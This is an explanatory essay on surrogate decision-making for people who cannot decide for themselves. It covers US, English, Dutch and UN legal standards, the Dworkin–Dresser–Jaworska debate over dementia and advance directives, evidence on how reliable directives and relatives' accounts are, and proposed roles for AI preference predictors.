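# Representing the preferences of people who cannot speak for themselves

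## Who speaks for people who cannot speak for themselves?

When people lose the ability to make their own decisions, somebody else has to decide for them. Doctors and lawyers call this surrogate or substitute decision-making. Most of the evidence about it comes from hospitals, where relatives decide about operations, ventilators and feeding tubes for patients who are unconscious or delirious or have dementia. Executors do a similar job for the dead, and agents do it for people who are well but cannot be reached. Over the past two decades, ethicists and computer scientists have also proposed software that would estimate what the person would want, and the newest proposals use large language models.

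In this invented but ordinary case, a 74-year-old widow arrives at a hospital unconscious after a large stroke, having left no written instructions. Her doctors can put in a feeding tube and keep her alive, probably with severe disability, or keep her comfortable and let her die. Her son wants the tube, but her daughter is certain that their mother would refuse it. The son lives in the mother's house, and both children expect to inherit. A doctor has run the hospital's language model over twenty years of her records, which include a note that she once visited a friend in a nursing home and said she would hate to end up like that. The model estimates a 70% chance that she would refuse the tube.

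The woman is the *represented person*, whose wishes are at stake and who cannot now state them. A *proxy* is anyone who speaks or decides for her, such as a relative, guardian, executor or institution. A *surrogate* is a proxy who makes medical decisions.

Incapacitated, dead and absent people can differ in whether they once had settled wishes and whether they could return to correct the proxy. The stroke patient had decades to form wishes, and she may or may not wake up. A patient in a passing delirium will probably recover and may have views on what the surrogate did, but a person with advanced dementia will not recover. The dead also had wishes, often recorded in a will, but they cannot correct an executor. Someone at sea or in a prison without a telephone can still make decisions and can overrule the proxy on returning, which gives the proxy a good reason to wait or to choose something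 reversible.

People who never had capacity, such as infants and adults with very severe cognitive disabilities from birth, have likes, dislikes and pains, but they have never formed a considered view of medical treatment that a proxy could reconstruct. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) describes the usual rule for children in this position as a judgement of what would be best for them overall.

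### Capacity, and the order of the standards

*Decision-making capacity* is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision when the person has to make it. Under the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)*, a model statute that US states can adopt, clinicians presume that an adult has capacity until an examination shows otherwise, and a patient may have capacity for one decision but not another. She might be unable to follow the risks of an operation and still know that she wants her daughter to decide. To appoint her daughter, she need only recognise who the daughter is and understand their relationship in general terms. The examiner cannot be her surrogate or a member of her family, which is a sensible precaution because a finding of incapacity gives a surrogate the power to decide for her.

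An *advance directive* is a document in which a person with capacity records treatment wishes, names a surrogate, or both. *Who Decides When a Patient Can't* (DeMartino, Dudzinski and colleagues, 2017) reports that roughly 20 to 29% of the US population has completed one.

Without a directive, surrogates use two standards, which *Surrogate Decision-Making Standards for Guardians* (Whitton and Frolik, 2012) defines for guardianship. Under *substituted judgment*, the surrogate chooses what the person would have chosen if still able to decide, and under *best interests*, whatever does the person the most good overall. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that substituted judgment combines a factual guess about what the patient would decide in these circumstances if they regained capacity with a moral claim that the surrogate ought to act on the answer. People can accept the moral claim and still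 doubt that anyone guesses accurately.

The usual order runs as follows in Funer and Hempeler (2026), *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*:

1. If the patient stated a wish about the treatment while able to, in a directive or in conversation, the surrogate follows it.
2. Otherwise the surrogate works out the patient's presumed wish from her values, her earlier choices and her remarks on related subjects.
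3. If nobody knows anything useful about her wishes or values, or if she never had capacity, the surrogate decides by best interests.

The steps overlap. Under the model act, a surrogate must follow directives and any other goals, preferences and wishes that are known or reasonably ascertainable, so the first two steps fall under one duty. The best-interests step also depends on the individual patient. A surrogate who reaches it must give primary consideration to what the patient is communicating now, including by gesture or expression, such as a grimace during treatment, and then consider the patient's values along with the medical risks and benefits.

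In the stroke case, the remark about the nursing home is too vague to be an instruction about feeding tubes, but it is evidence for the second step, as are the children's memories. The model's 70% estimate is also evidence for that step, though it partly duplicates the other evidence because the records the doctor gave the model included the remark.

### How often patients need a surrogate

In a 2014 study of two US hospitals, Alexia Torke and colleagues looked at patients aged 65 and over whose doctors said a major decision was pending. They found that 47.4% needed a surrogate for at least some decisions within 48 hours of admission. This is not a rate of incapacity, because the study covered only patients facing major decisions and included decisions that patient and surrogate made together. Later reviews give more direct estimates. Funer and Hempeler report that a quarter to a third of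 hospitalised adults lack decision-making capacity at the time of key decisions, as do 40 to 45% of psychiatric inpatients. According to DeMartino and colleagues, the share exceeds 90% in some intensive care units.

Clinicians often fail to recognise that a patient lacks the capacity to make medical decisions. *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, a study of trainee doctors, cites research in which 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity and clinicians recognised this in only 42% of them. If these figures are typical, many people who need a surrogate are consenting to treatment without one.

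### Which relative decides

Pope (2012) lists five ways in which an American surrogate can get authority. The patient can appoint someone in a directive or tell a clinician whom she wants. A court can appoint a guardian. If nobody has been appointed in these ways, a clinician can turn to a default surrogate, usually a relative, under the state's rules. Special arrangements cover patients who have nobody.

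Default rules matter most because few people write directives. DeMartino and colleagues reviewed the statutes in force in March 2016 in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Of these 51 jurisdictions, 41 allowed a default surrogate for at least some decisions. Thirty-five ranked the candidates, though seven of those did so only for decisions about life-sustaining treatment. Spouses, children and parents always ranked near the top. After fourth place the lists varied widely, with some states including friends or a hospital ethics committee and others allowing only relatives.

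The 2023 model act has a longer list of default surrogates than its 1993 predecessor. Any adult whom the patient has identified, even orally, ranks first, followed by the spouse or domestic partner. Adult children and parents share the next place. The list continues with a live-in partner, siblings, grandchildren and grandparents, someone who has routinely helped the patient make decisions, and certain stepchildren. It ends with any adult who has shown special care for the patient and knows her values. The Delaware Code's *Default surrogate* section (2025) follows this order closely. *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025) reports that Utah was the second state to adopt the act.

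The widow's son and daughter rank equally on the list, so her doctors face a tie. Under the model act, a majority within the class decides. If the class splits evenly, the clinician must try to reach members who have not yet given a view, so a third child living abroad could break the tie by telephone. If the tie remains, the state's other law on incapacity applies, which may mean asking a court to appoint a guardian.

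The same family would face different rules elsewhere. In 2016, DeMartino and colleagues found that 14 states settled such disputes by majority rule and seven required consensus. South Korea's hierarchy also typically requires relatives of equal rank to agree, according to *When advance directives clash with family consent*. The California provision reproduced by FindLaw lets the health care provider choose the surrogate from a list of relatives and friends, so the doctor could pick the daughter.

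The Uniform Law Commission considered and rejected that approach, partly because a surrogate is meant to be a check on the professionals, and a doctor who may choose the surrogate can choose one who agrees with the doctor. The commissioners also cite research in which most Americans name a spouse first and a child second. That research supports the top of the list but provides little evidence about the lower places, and DeMartino and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether particular rankings matched what patients want. If the list produces a bad match, the model act lets the patient disqualify that relative by any clear sign, even after losing capacity.

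### How the law varies

Two court cases shaped American practice. Both were about young women in a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient may open her eyes but shows no awareness. In *In re Quinlan* (1976), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed Karen Ann Quinlan's father, as her guardian, to have her ventilator withdrawn if her doctors and a hospital ethics committee agreed that she had no reasonable prospect of recovering awareness. The judges relied on her family's best judgement of what she would choose and gave little weight to remarks she had made to friends.

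*Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990) let Missouri place less trust in families than *Quinlan* had. Nancy Cruzan's parents wanted to stop her tube feeding, and the US Supreme Court held that the state could first require clear and convincing evidence of her own wishes. The majority observed that close relatives will not necessarily want what the patient would have wanted. Under *Quinlan*, the widow's children could probably decide for her if they agreed with each other, but even then, one remark about a nursing home might well not be enough evidence to meet Missouri's standard.

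States passed advance-directive laws after these cases and began drafting default-surrogate statutes in the 1990s. As a result, medicine now has a fairly stable order of standards, but guardianship law is less consistent. Whitton and Frolik examined the main adult guardianship statutes of 52 US jurisdictions and found no general decision-making standard in 28 of them. Eighteen contained substituted-judgment language, on a deliberately generous count, and six mentioned only best interests. In half of the 28 jurisdictions without a standard, the statute gave a guardian roughly the powers of a parent over a child, which is an odd model for adults who have long made their own decisions.

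The direction of change is unclear too. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020) described US states as moving towards best interests, but the 2023 model act keeps substituted judgment first. Australian law has mostly moved from best interests to what the patient would decide, according to *Culture, ethics and clinical practice for intensivists managing end of life care*.

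Relatives have less power in England and Wales. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, neither child could decide for the widow unless she had appointed that child as her attorney or a court had appointed the child as her deputy. Otherwise, her doctors would decide in her best interests after consulting both children, and a lasting dispute would go to the Court of Protection. "Best interests" here differs from what an American reader might expect, because section 4 of the act requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially any written statement, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced her. Batteux and colleagues therefore describe UK legislation as combining the two standards. A valid advance refusal of treatment would bind the doctors if it covered the situation.

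Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. In its first General Comment (2014), the committee that monitors the treaty argued that governments should replace substitute decision-making with support for the person's own decisions. If significant efforts fail to establish what an adult wants, the committee said, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the person's best interests. The comment is influential but does not bind states. The United Kingdom ratified the convention but kept its Mental Capacity Act 2005, and the United States signed the convention but never ratified it. Spain has replaced verdicts of incapacity with orders for support.

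For the widow, the committee's approach would differ little from substituted judgment, since under both her doctors would consult the same notes and the same children. The two approaches differ more for a man with dementia who is awake and asking for something his earlier self would have refused, because the committee does not accept loss of mental capacity as a reason to set his present will aside. The committee's approach is also weak when nothing is known about the person, because the interpreter will probably fall back on some idea of what is good for them and call it interpretation.

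### Three roles for an AI

The hospital could use its language model as an adviser to the proxy, as an advocate for the patient, or as the decision-maker.

When the model serves as an adviser, it supplies an estimate and the evidence for it, and the children decide. Annette Rid and David Wendler, who formally proposed a statistical predictor of patients' choices in 2014, intended a similar role for it. Funer and Hempeler recount the three uses Rid and Wendler suggested: a discussion aid, a weak default that stands unless the surrogate objects, and a strong default that gives way only to a compelling reason. Under the strong default, the surrogate is closer to someone appealing a decision than to someone making it. The effect of even a discussion aid depends on how the children use it, since they can ignore the 70% estimate if they dislike it or treat it as proof if they like it.

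An AI advocate would have no vote but would work on the patient's behalf. It would search for evidence of her wishes, make sure everyone knew about the nursing-home remark, and object if the discussion drifted towards what suited the family or the hospital. England already uses human advocates in some cases. When a patient without capacity faces serious medical treatment and has no suitable relative or friend to consult, the health service must normally instruct an independent mental capacity advocate, who reports on the patient's likely wishes and can challenge the decision. An advocate needs more independence than an adviser does, and an AI that the hospital buys and configures may not have it.

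The boldest proposals make the AI the decision-maker. Lamanna and Byrne suggested an "autonomy algorithm" that would use health records and social media to estimate whether a patient would consent to a treatment. Funer and Hempeler report a later proposal to give such an algorithm authority ahead of family members wherever no legally authorised surrogate exists. Under the American model act, an algorithm could not serve as an agent or a default surrogate, because both must be adults or emancipated minors. It also could not be a court-appointed guardian, which must be a person or, where state law allows, an organisation or a public agency. The later proposal's effect would also vary by country. In Delaware the widow's children are lawful default surrogates, so the algorithm would not replace them, but in England it would rank ahead of both children because neither has legal authority to decide.

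## Which wishes count: those a person had before or those they show now?

Before an AI can estimate what someone wants, the people who build or use it must decide which of that person's wishes it should estimate. This choice hardly matters yet for the widow with the stroke, because she is unconscious and her only wishes are the ones she formed before she fell ill. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska notes that lawyers first developed directives and substituted judgment for patients in this condition, who have no present interests that could compete with their earlier ones. If the widow wakes up badly disabled and turns out to enjoy her days, her old and new wishes may conflict. In dementia, such a conflict can last for years.

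### Margo

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known, as Carter recounts in *Advance Directives* (2022). In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while she still had capacity, had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she then catches pneumonia and her doctors could give her antibiotic tablets, an example from *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*.

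Most people's first reaction is to give her the tablets. Dworkin thought the doctors should withhold them, and he had two arguments.

Dworkin's first argument is that respect for autonomy protects a person's capacity to live by her own sense of what is important. Margo has lost that capacity, in his view, so her doctors should follow the last decision she made with it, the directive. He rejected the common view that people should make their own choices because they generally know their own interests best, since people are allowed to smoke for decades against their own interests.

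Dworkin's second argument concerns Margo's welfare. People have *experiential interests* in how life feels, such as enjoying a meal or avoiding boredom. They also have *critical interests* in getting what they value, whether or not they ever feel the result. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and Dworkin thought it made sense to preserve the boat for the sailor's sake even after his death. Margo's pleasure in painting is an experiential interest, while her old wish to avoid ending her life with dementia is a critical one. She can no longer think about her life as a whole, so she cannot replace that wish with a new one. Dworkin concluded that living on is bad for Margo even though she enjoys it.

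The boat example makes it plausible that an interest can outlast a person's awareness of it. Dworkin's ranking is harder to defend because it requires even a modest critical interest to outweigh experiential interests that are all the person has left. Jaworska argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a period of senility can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, whereas Margo's survival is at stake.

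The directive may also rest on a prediction. Some people refuse treatment in advance because they expect to be frightened and miserable. If that was Margo's reason, she was wrong about how she would feel now, and giving her antibiotics would not go against anything she valued. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, which defends Dworkin, objects that his story leaves out Margo's early dementia, when she may well have been confused and afraid. That is a fair point about the disease, but withholding antibiotics now would not undo any distress she has already been through.

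### Dresser and Jaworska

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, argued in 1986 that surrogates should decide according to the patient's present interests. A decision can affect only the present and the future, so if Margo's old interests went unfulfilled, that is unfortunate but nobody can repair it. This argument works for past pleasures but is much weaker for critical interests, because people can still carry out a past wish about how a life should end.

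Dresser also makes an argument about identity. On one influential theory, a person continues to exist through links of memory, belief and intention. Severe dementia breaks so many of these links that, on this theory, the woman who signed the directive may no longer exist. Her directive would then be one person's instructions about how to treat another.

Taken literally, this is hard to believe. Nobody executes Margo's will or considers her husband a widower. The philosopher David DeGrazia pointed out that humans may be fundamentally conscious minds and persons for only part of their lives, in which case someone could lose the abilities of a person and still exist. Philosophers who accept that a new individual has appeared do not all give priority to that individual's wishes. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock thought that if the successor was no longer a person, the earlier self had "something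 like a property right" over what happened to her. That is troubling, because the successor can still feel pain. Jeff McMahan argued more moderately that concern for one's future self should weaken as the psychological links weaken. This fits a gradual disease better, though McMahan still gave priority to the earlier self in a case like Margo's.

Dresser can defend Margo's present interests without the identity argument, because Margo can enjoy or suffer whatever happens next and her earlier self cannot. This gives those interests real weight, but it does not show that they should always override her earlier wishes.

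In 1999, Jaworska disputed Dworkin's premises that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and that they lack the capacity for autonomy. She argued that he had conflated two abilities, holding values and working out how to act on them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may forget what she was doing every few minutes and still believe that helping people is good. In Jaworska's view, such a woman keeps her authority, and her surrogate's job is to help her act on what she values.

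By Carter's account, Jaworska used three signs to tell values from mere likings: the person thinks she is right to care about the thing, it affects her sense of her own worth, and it matters to her apart from any experience she gets from it. A mother who wants her daughter to be safe, even if she will never hear how the daughter is doing, clearly shows the third sign.

It is less clear that Margo still has values. Painting the same picture every day could express a value or simply be pleasant, and Firlik's description does not show which. Jaworska's argument is also less help to people in the last stages of dementia, who may have no values left. Seana Shiffrin required less, arguing that anyone who can still make choices and exercise a will has a claim to have those choices protected. Dworkin's defenders can answer that a mere preference matters less than a conviction.

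They can also say that values which appear during dementia are not really the person's own. Carter compares them with values someone expresses under a powerful hallucinogen. But that person can disown those values once the drug wears off, whereas Margo will not recover and disown her contentment.

Carter proposes asking what is authentic to the person, counting her current settled dispositions as well as her past decisions. People's values change without anyone calling it a betrayal. At eighteen, Carter sang in a band and was certain that life would be incomplete without a chance at a music career, but gave up the idea after realizing the band was bad. Carter concludes that doctors should overrule the directive of someone like Margo when the treatment is painless and would save her life.

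The case for giving Margo the tablets is stronger than the case against, but only because she is content and the treatment is easy to bear.

### Three versions of the same question

Under substituted judgment, the surrogate asks what Margo would have chosen, but this does not avoid the dispute. The standard is "indeterminate in content", as Broström, Johansson and Nielsen argued in *What the patient would have decided* (2007). It does not specify how much capacity, or what outlook and circumstances, the surrogate should imagine the patient having.

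The surrogate could imagine Margo as she was when she last had capacity. Or the surrogate could imagine her lucid for an hour, aware of her present life and about to return to it, much as the New Jersey court imagined Karen Ann Quinlan. The surrogate could also imagine a Margo who has adapted to her condition and values her life as it is now, but can weigh a medical decision.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose her doctors can offer comfort care alone (a 20% chance of survival), tablets in the nursing home (60%) or a drip in hospital (80%). Hospital terrifies her, so going there would lower her welfare by 2 points. Let *v* be the value she places on surviving with dementia, with death at zero. Each option is then worth her chance of survival times *v*, minus 2 if she goes to hospital.

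| Version of Margo | *v* | Comfort care | Tablets | Hospital | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she last was | −5 | −1 | −3 | −6 | Comfort care |
| Briefly lucid | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 | Tablets |
| Adapted | 20 | 4 | 12 | 14 | Hospital |

The earlier Margo thinks life with dementia is worse than death. The lucid Margo still dislikes being dependent, but she sees that she is not as miserable as she expected, so she accepts an easy treatment and refuses a frightening one. The adapted Margo would put up with a bad week in hospital to get back to her painting. Tablets are better than comfort care whenever *v* is above zero, and hospital is better than tablets once *v* passes 10. All three versions agree about the medical facts, so better medical predictions would not resolve their disagreement.

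Each version has a drawback. The earlier Margo had never lived with dementia. The lucid Margo is hypothetical, and she might be more horrified by her condition than the earlier one was. The adapted Margo will tend to approve of whatever state she is in, and a person with dementia may have forgotten her objections without reconsidering them.

Even a correct prediction of what a patient would choose may carry little weight. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) discusses an argument by the philosopher Daniel Brudney about two Jehovah's Witnesses who would both refuse a blood transfusion. One has been devout for many years, while the other converted recently, is not very devout and has belonged to several faiths. Brudney thinks the refusal should count for much more in the first man's case, because he has held his values for a long time, they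 fit together, and he has reflected on them and is committed to them. An AI could give a 95% chance of refusal for both men and miss this difference.

### The Dutch case

Dutch judges have had to choose between the wishes a patient expressed earlier and those she shows later. Since 2002, doctors in the Netherlands have been exempt from punishment for euthanasia if they meet certain criteria, including a voluntary and well-considered request and unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. If a patient can no longer express her will, a written request can replace a spoken one. The criteria then apply "mutatis mutandis", or with the necessary changes, but parliament did not specify what those changes are.

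Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, describes the case of a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Her mother had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia, and she was determined to avoid the same end. Soon after her diagnosis she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband, while she was "still somewhat competent". In January 2015 she changed the wording to "when I consider the time right". Over the following year she often said at home that she wanted to die, but not now.

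When she entered a nursing home, her husband asked its geriatrician to act on the document. The geriatrician asked the woman several times whether she wanted to die, and she answered with something like "not now, it has not gotten that bad yet". In April 2016, after talking to her husband and daughter, the geriatrician secretly put a sedative in her coffee. The woman drew back when the geriatrician inserted the drip. During the injection she woke and tried to sit up, and her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician finished.

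A review committee found that the two versions of the directive conflicted and that the doctor should have erred on the side of caution. A disciplinary board reprimanded her, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Prosecutors then brought the first criminal case under the 2002 law. The District Court in The Hague cleared her, reasoning that the directive would have been pointless if the woman had wanted euthanasia only while she could still choose the moment herself. In April 2020 the Supreme Court upheld that judgment and set aside the warning.

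The Dutch Supreme Court explained in *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) that doctors may look beyond the wording of a request to other evidence of what the patient intended. Buijsen adds that, under the ruling, what a patient says after she has lost the ability to form a will does not automatically cancel her request. Both points favour her earlier wishes. Her present condition still matters, because the doctor must find unbearable suffering, and her words or behaviour may show that she is not in the condition she described. Margo, in Dworkin's example, could not receive euthanasia under these rules because she is not suffering. His example is about refusing treatment, but the Dutch judges still allowed a patient's present experience to override her earlier wishes, and he did not.

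The ruling is least convincing in how it treats the woman's answer of "not now". She had written that she wanted euthanasia when she considered the time right, and when the doctor asked, she said that it was not. To disregard that answer, the judges had to decide that she could no longer consider the question. Buijsen objects that they relied on old parliamentary papers and never mentioned fundamental rights, including the right to life, though he allows that they may have reached the best reading anyway.

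Officials relaxed the guidance for doctors later that year, according to DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020). Such cases remain rare. Buijsen counts 947 reported cases of euthanasia involving dementia from 2012 to 2019, of which 14 were based on a written directive. NL Times' *10,341 euthanasia deaths last year, up 3.8%* (2026) reports 499 dementia cases in 2025 and says the review committees handled 11 involving people who could no longer make the request themselves. Doctors can still refuse. In the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the committees' chair stresses that euthanasia is not a right and suggests that refusals may outnumber the cases that go ahead.

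### Food and drink in the United States

Fourteen US jurisdictions now allow doctors to prescribe lethal medication to terminally ill patients, but people with dementia can almost never use these laws because they usually lose the capacity to ask before they are within six months of death. In *Four End-of-Life Options to Avoid Living with Advanced Dementia* (2026), Thaddeus Pope, Hope Wechkin and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians learn about other options. One is to stop eating and drinking, which they describe as legal in every state. They cite a hospice where all 20 patients who started this continued until they died, 4 to 23 days later.

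A person who does this while she still has capacity may have to give up good months or years. Some people would rather write a directive telling carers to limit or stop feeding them by hand once their dementia is advanced, and geriatricians are now debating whether carers should comply. Wayne Shelton and colleagues argue that directives should count for less in feeding decisions than people have often assumed.

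Feeding is a harder case than antibiotics because the patient responds to it several times a day. If she opens her mouth for the spoon, her carers have to decide whether that is a reflex, a liking for food or a choice to go on eating. Jaworska would probably not call it a value, but on Shiffrin's view it could be an exercise of will. An AI reading the nursing home's mealtime notes would face the same problem. The notes are strong evidence of what she wants now but very weak evidence of what she wanted ten years ago.

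### Predicted preferences and best interests

A *patient preference predictor* (PPP) is an algorithm that predicts a patient's treatment choice from the stated choices of similar people. Its supporters usually present it as a tool for substituted judgment, but critics object that facts about other people are the wrong basis for a decision that is supposed to be the patient's own. In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that predictors would be useful even if this objection were right, because they could make best-interests decisions, which are common in intensive care, more accurate, more consistent and faster. They call this use a "safe harbour", a fairly uncontroversial place to develop and test the technology.

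The argument is persuasive when nobody knows anything about the patient. Surrogates applying the best-interests standard have traditionally asked what a reasonable person would want, and a survey of similar people is better evidence of that than a doctor's guess. Most theories of welfare also hold that getting what one values is a large part of what makes a life go well.

It is weaker for someone like Margo. If developers train the predictor on healthy people's answers about dementia, it will reproduce those people's fears. A doctor who treats the result as evidence of Margo's best interests will side with her earlier self without noticing. Developers could instead train it on the answers of people with dementia who can still respond. That would bring it closer to the adapted Margo, though most of these people will have milder dementia than she does.

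### What the AI has to be told

An AI's instructions therefore have to state whose preferences it should estimate, at what time, and under what idealisation, meaning which changes to the real person it should imagine. For the widow, a hospital might ask what she would have chosen the day before her stroke, with the values she held then, if she had known her present prognosis and how people with similar disabilities rate their lives. If the hospital left out those ratings, the model might give a higher chance that she would refuse the feeding tube. If the hospital asked instead about her values after a year of living with the disability, the chance might fall well below the original 70%.

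In England, an AI that estimated only a person's past wishes would omit part of what the Mental Capacity Act requires. The simplest precaution is to ask the AI for an estimate under each version. If all three of Margo's versions favoured the tablets, her doctors could treat her without settling the argument between Dworkin and Dresser. If the estimates differ, the AI should report each one separately with its assumptions, because averaging them would hide a moral choice that her proxies and doctors still have to make.

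## How reliable are written directives and relatives' accounts?

Doctors usually have two sources of evidence about a patient's preferences, a document she wrote and the people who know her. Researchers have tested both for decades, and both are less reliable than most families assume.

### Why directives fail

A directive works only if a person knows what she wants, writes it down clearly and gets it to the people treating her, and if they then follow it.

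Most people never write a directive. Even in a 2017 study that Funer and Hempeler cite, which gives one of the higher American figures, only about one adult in three had a directive of any kind. In the survey *Older patients and intensive care*, 35.7% of the older patients interviewed said they had never thought about life support. Only about half of the patients had enough cognitive function to answer the questions, so it was probably too late for many of the others to write a directive.

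A written directive may not fit the decision. Funer and Hempeler describe many directives as vague or inapplicable. Suppose the widow had written "no heroic measures". Her children would disagree about whether that ruled out a feeding tube, because her daughter would consider it heroic and her son would consider it food. If she had instead refused a feeding tube "if I get dementia", her directive would be clear but wouldn't apply, because she has a different illness.

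Medical orders also often fail to reflect patients' wishes, even when the patients have decided what they want and told someone. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study at several hospitals in which the orders in the medical record agreed with patients' expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time.

People can also give a clear instruction because they are mistaken about the treatment. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, analysed a questionnaire that 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 and over completed in 2019 and 2020. Asked whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped, 65.2% said yes. They were also asked how likely a 70-year-old in Switzerland was to leave hospital alive after CPR performed outside hospital. The true figure is below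 8%. Only 9.3% of respondents chose the correct band, 0 to 25%, from four options, which is fewer than would be expected from random guessing.

After adjusting for age, education, health and other differences, Meier and colleagues found that people who chose the right band were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR. This doesn't prove that the mistake makes people want CPR, since people who dislike the idea of it may have read more about it. The question also didn't mention comfort care, so some respondents may have thought that doctors would abandon them if they refused CPR. And a fit 58-year-old can reasonably expect better odds than an average 70-year-old. But Meier and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which most people declined CPR after clinicians explained the odds. Many people who accept CPR on a directive form would probably refuse it after an honest conversation about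 survival.

### SUPPORT and the case against living wills

SUPPORT, an American trial with seriously ill hospital patients, aimed to improve conversations. According to *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, the investigators enrolled 2,652 patients in the intervention group and 2,152 in the control group. All had one of nine illnesses and were in one of five teaching hospitals. The intervention group received extra information, counselling and support, with nurses assigned to the programme.

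In *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (1995), Connors and colleagues reported that the programme they tested did not improve care or patient outcomes. It also did not reduce the use of hospital resources (adjusted ratio between the groups 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.12). The investigators concluded that more communication between patients and doctors, the usual remedy, might not be enough to change established practice.

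People have argued ever since about why the intervention failed. *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* lists eleven possible explanations. Perhaps doctors found the nurses too easy to ignore, or the programme was too polite, or it started too late in each patient's illness. The most radical suggestion is that improving individual decisions was the wrong way to improve the experience of dying patients. SUPPORT tested conversation rather than documents, so it is only indirect evidence about directives, but it suggests a hospital can work hard to find out what patients want and then treat them much as before.

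Angela Fagerlin, a research scientist, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, went further in *Enough* (2004). They argued that promoting living wills, the kind of directive that gives treatment instructions, had not produced results and that supporters should abandon the policy. In *Living Wills*, a newspaper article about the court fight between Terri Schiavo's husband and her parents over her end-of-life wishes, they complained that too few people had such documents. By the time of *The Death of the Living Will* (2005), they had concluded that the campaign's benefits did not justify its costs.

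Schneider's deeper objection to living wills is that there is little reason to expect people to predict what they will want in circumstances they have never experienced. People have great trouble predicting even which snacks they will want or which groceries they will buy next week, Schneider says in *New report living wills doomed to failure*.

This argument proves less than it seems to. A devout Jehovah's Witness may not know which crisps she will want on Thursday but still know that she will refuse blood. Living wills should work best when the instruction follows from a settled conviction, and worst when it depends on predicting how something will feel. Fagerlin and Schneider's position is also narrower than their titles suggest. They could imagine recommending a living will to a patient whose medical situation is plain and whose crisis is imminent, and they did not object to durable powers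 of attorney, which name a surrogate.

### Changes of mind, and how strictly to read a directive

Even a well-informed directive can go out of date. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) say that about 70% of patients' end-of-life preferences stay stable over time. In the standard review of the subject, Catherine Auriemma and colleagues (2014) found that preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill patients than among older adults without a serious illness. That fits Fagerlin and Schneider's exception for patients whose crisis is close.

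If about three preferences in ten change, doctors who follow old directives to the letter will sometimes give patients what they no longer want. But people also waver when they are in pain or have slept badly, so the newer wish is not automatically the better one. Repetition helps distinguish a lasting wish from a passing one. If the widow had refused a feeding tube three times in ten years, an AI should give those refusals much more weight than a box she ticked once in a lawyer's office.

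Patients also disagree about how binding their own directives should be, so two patients can sign the same wording and mean it differently. In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway a doctor and a surrogate should have to override that choice if doing so seemed best for the patient. Of the patients, 39% would allow no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway.

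Many people would rather hand over the whole decision. In *Older patients and intensive care*, 73.1% preferred to delegate decisions about life-sustaining measures, and they named doctors and relatives equally often. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* pooled four studies and estimated that 54% of patients wanted a surrogate to decide. The confidence interval was wide (17 to 90%) because one study had reported just 2%, and without that study the estimate rose to 71%. Delegating a decision is different from letting someone override one already made, but in both cases the patient has a view about who should make the final decision.

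A directive form could ask in one line how much leeway the patient wants to allow in following it. Without the answer, an AI will misjudge the 31% of Sehgal's patients who wanted complete leeway if it follows every directive to the letter, or the 39% who wanted none if it treats every directive as one piece of evidence among many.

### Could better tools rescue directives?

Funer and Hempeler think that excitement about predicting people's wishes has distracted developers from the simpler job of helping people state them. A patient's recorded choice is direct evidence of what she wants, while a prediction is inferred from other information. They therefore want more investment in digital *advance care planning*, in which patients work out their goals and preferences for future care with professionals.

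Several tools address specific problems with directives. Registries and platforms such as MyDirectives store a directive where a hospital can find it, and prompts in electronic records remind doctors to raise the subject. Structured templates can expose contradictions while the person can still resolve them. The website PREPARE for Your Care helps people consider their values and produce a document. The DiAD app simulates future states of health so that users can consider what living in them would be like. A language model could add ordinary conversation, simpler wording and information about likely outcomes, which the Swiss respondents badly needed.

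AI could also supply a first draft. Funer and Hempeler describe a "resuscitation decision algorithm" that shows a user what percentage of similar people would choose CPR if the chance of surviving to discharge were above a given level. They suggest a similar use for a *personalised patient preference predictor* (P4), which is built on the individual's own words, records or answers, usually with a language model. While a person still had capacity, the P4 would forecast her choices, and she could accept or change the forecast.

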